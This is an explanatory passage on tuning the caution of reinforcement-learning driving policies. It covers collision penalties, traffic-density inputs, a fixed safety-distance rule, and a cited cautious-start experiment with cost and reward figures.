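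But changing the collision penalty is a crude substitute for giving the policy the traffic density as an input. A collision is just as harmful on an open road, and a lower penalty may make the car less careful about every hazard, including those that are no rarer in light traffic, such as animals crossing the road. A density reading changes only the policy's predictions, to match what it learned in that kind of traffic. Han and Feng's method has a sounder basis for adjusting caution, because it uses how much evidence the car has about its surroundings.

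### Misreading congestion as light traffic

Any remedy that lets a car speed up on an open road could also make it speed up in the wrong place. In the braking example, mistaking congestion for light traffic is almost four times as bad as the reverse, so the car should hold its speed only when the probability of light traffic is at least 79%.

With a higher penalty for failing to slow, the car must be much more certain that traffic is light before it holds speed. If the penalty is 40 points instead of 10, holding speed in light traffic is still better than slowing, but only by 0.1 points, while mistaking congestion for light traffic now loses 7.5 points. The car should then slow unless it is almost 99% likely that traffic is light, so even with a good sensor it may drive cautiously on most open roads. That caution would be excessive if the car knew the regime for certain, but it is the right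 response to the information available.

A fixed safety rule can change the calculation. Suppose the car always keeps enough distance to stop behind its leader, so that failing to slow early leads to harsh braking, with a penalty of only 3 points, instead of a crash. Mistaking congestion for light traffic then loses 0.1 points, and the opposite mistake loses 0.47. Slowing is the better choice only when congestion is more than 82% likely. A policy without any cue would hold its speed everywhere if the two regimes were equally common. The safety rule can therefore reduce excess caution as well as collisions, provided it doesn't require needlessly long gaps.

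Starting cautiously is another protection. Han and Feng tested it on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a safety cost limit of 10. Without the cautious start, their method had an average cost of 10.1 and a reward of 54.2. With it, the cost fell to 8.9, within the limit, but the reward also fell by about 8.5%, to 49.6. A car would have to become cautious again whenever the traffic changed, not only at the start of a trip.

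Engineers could train two policies on the same mix of traffic and give only one of them a traffic density reading. If the policy with the reading drove faster on an open road and had no more collisions, the other policy would be too cautious because it lacked the reading. Engineers could then run the first policy in congestion with its reading stuck at a light-traffic value to measure how many collisions a faulty sensor could cause.
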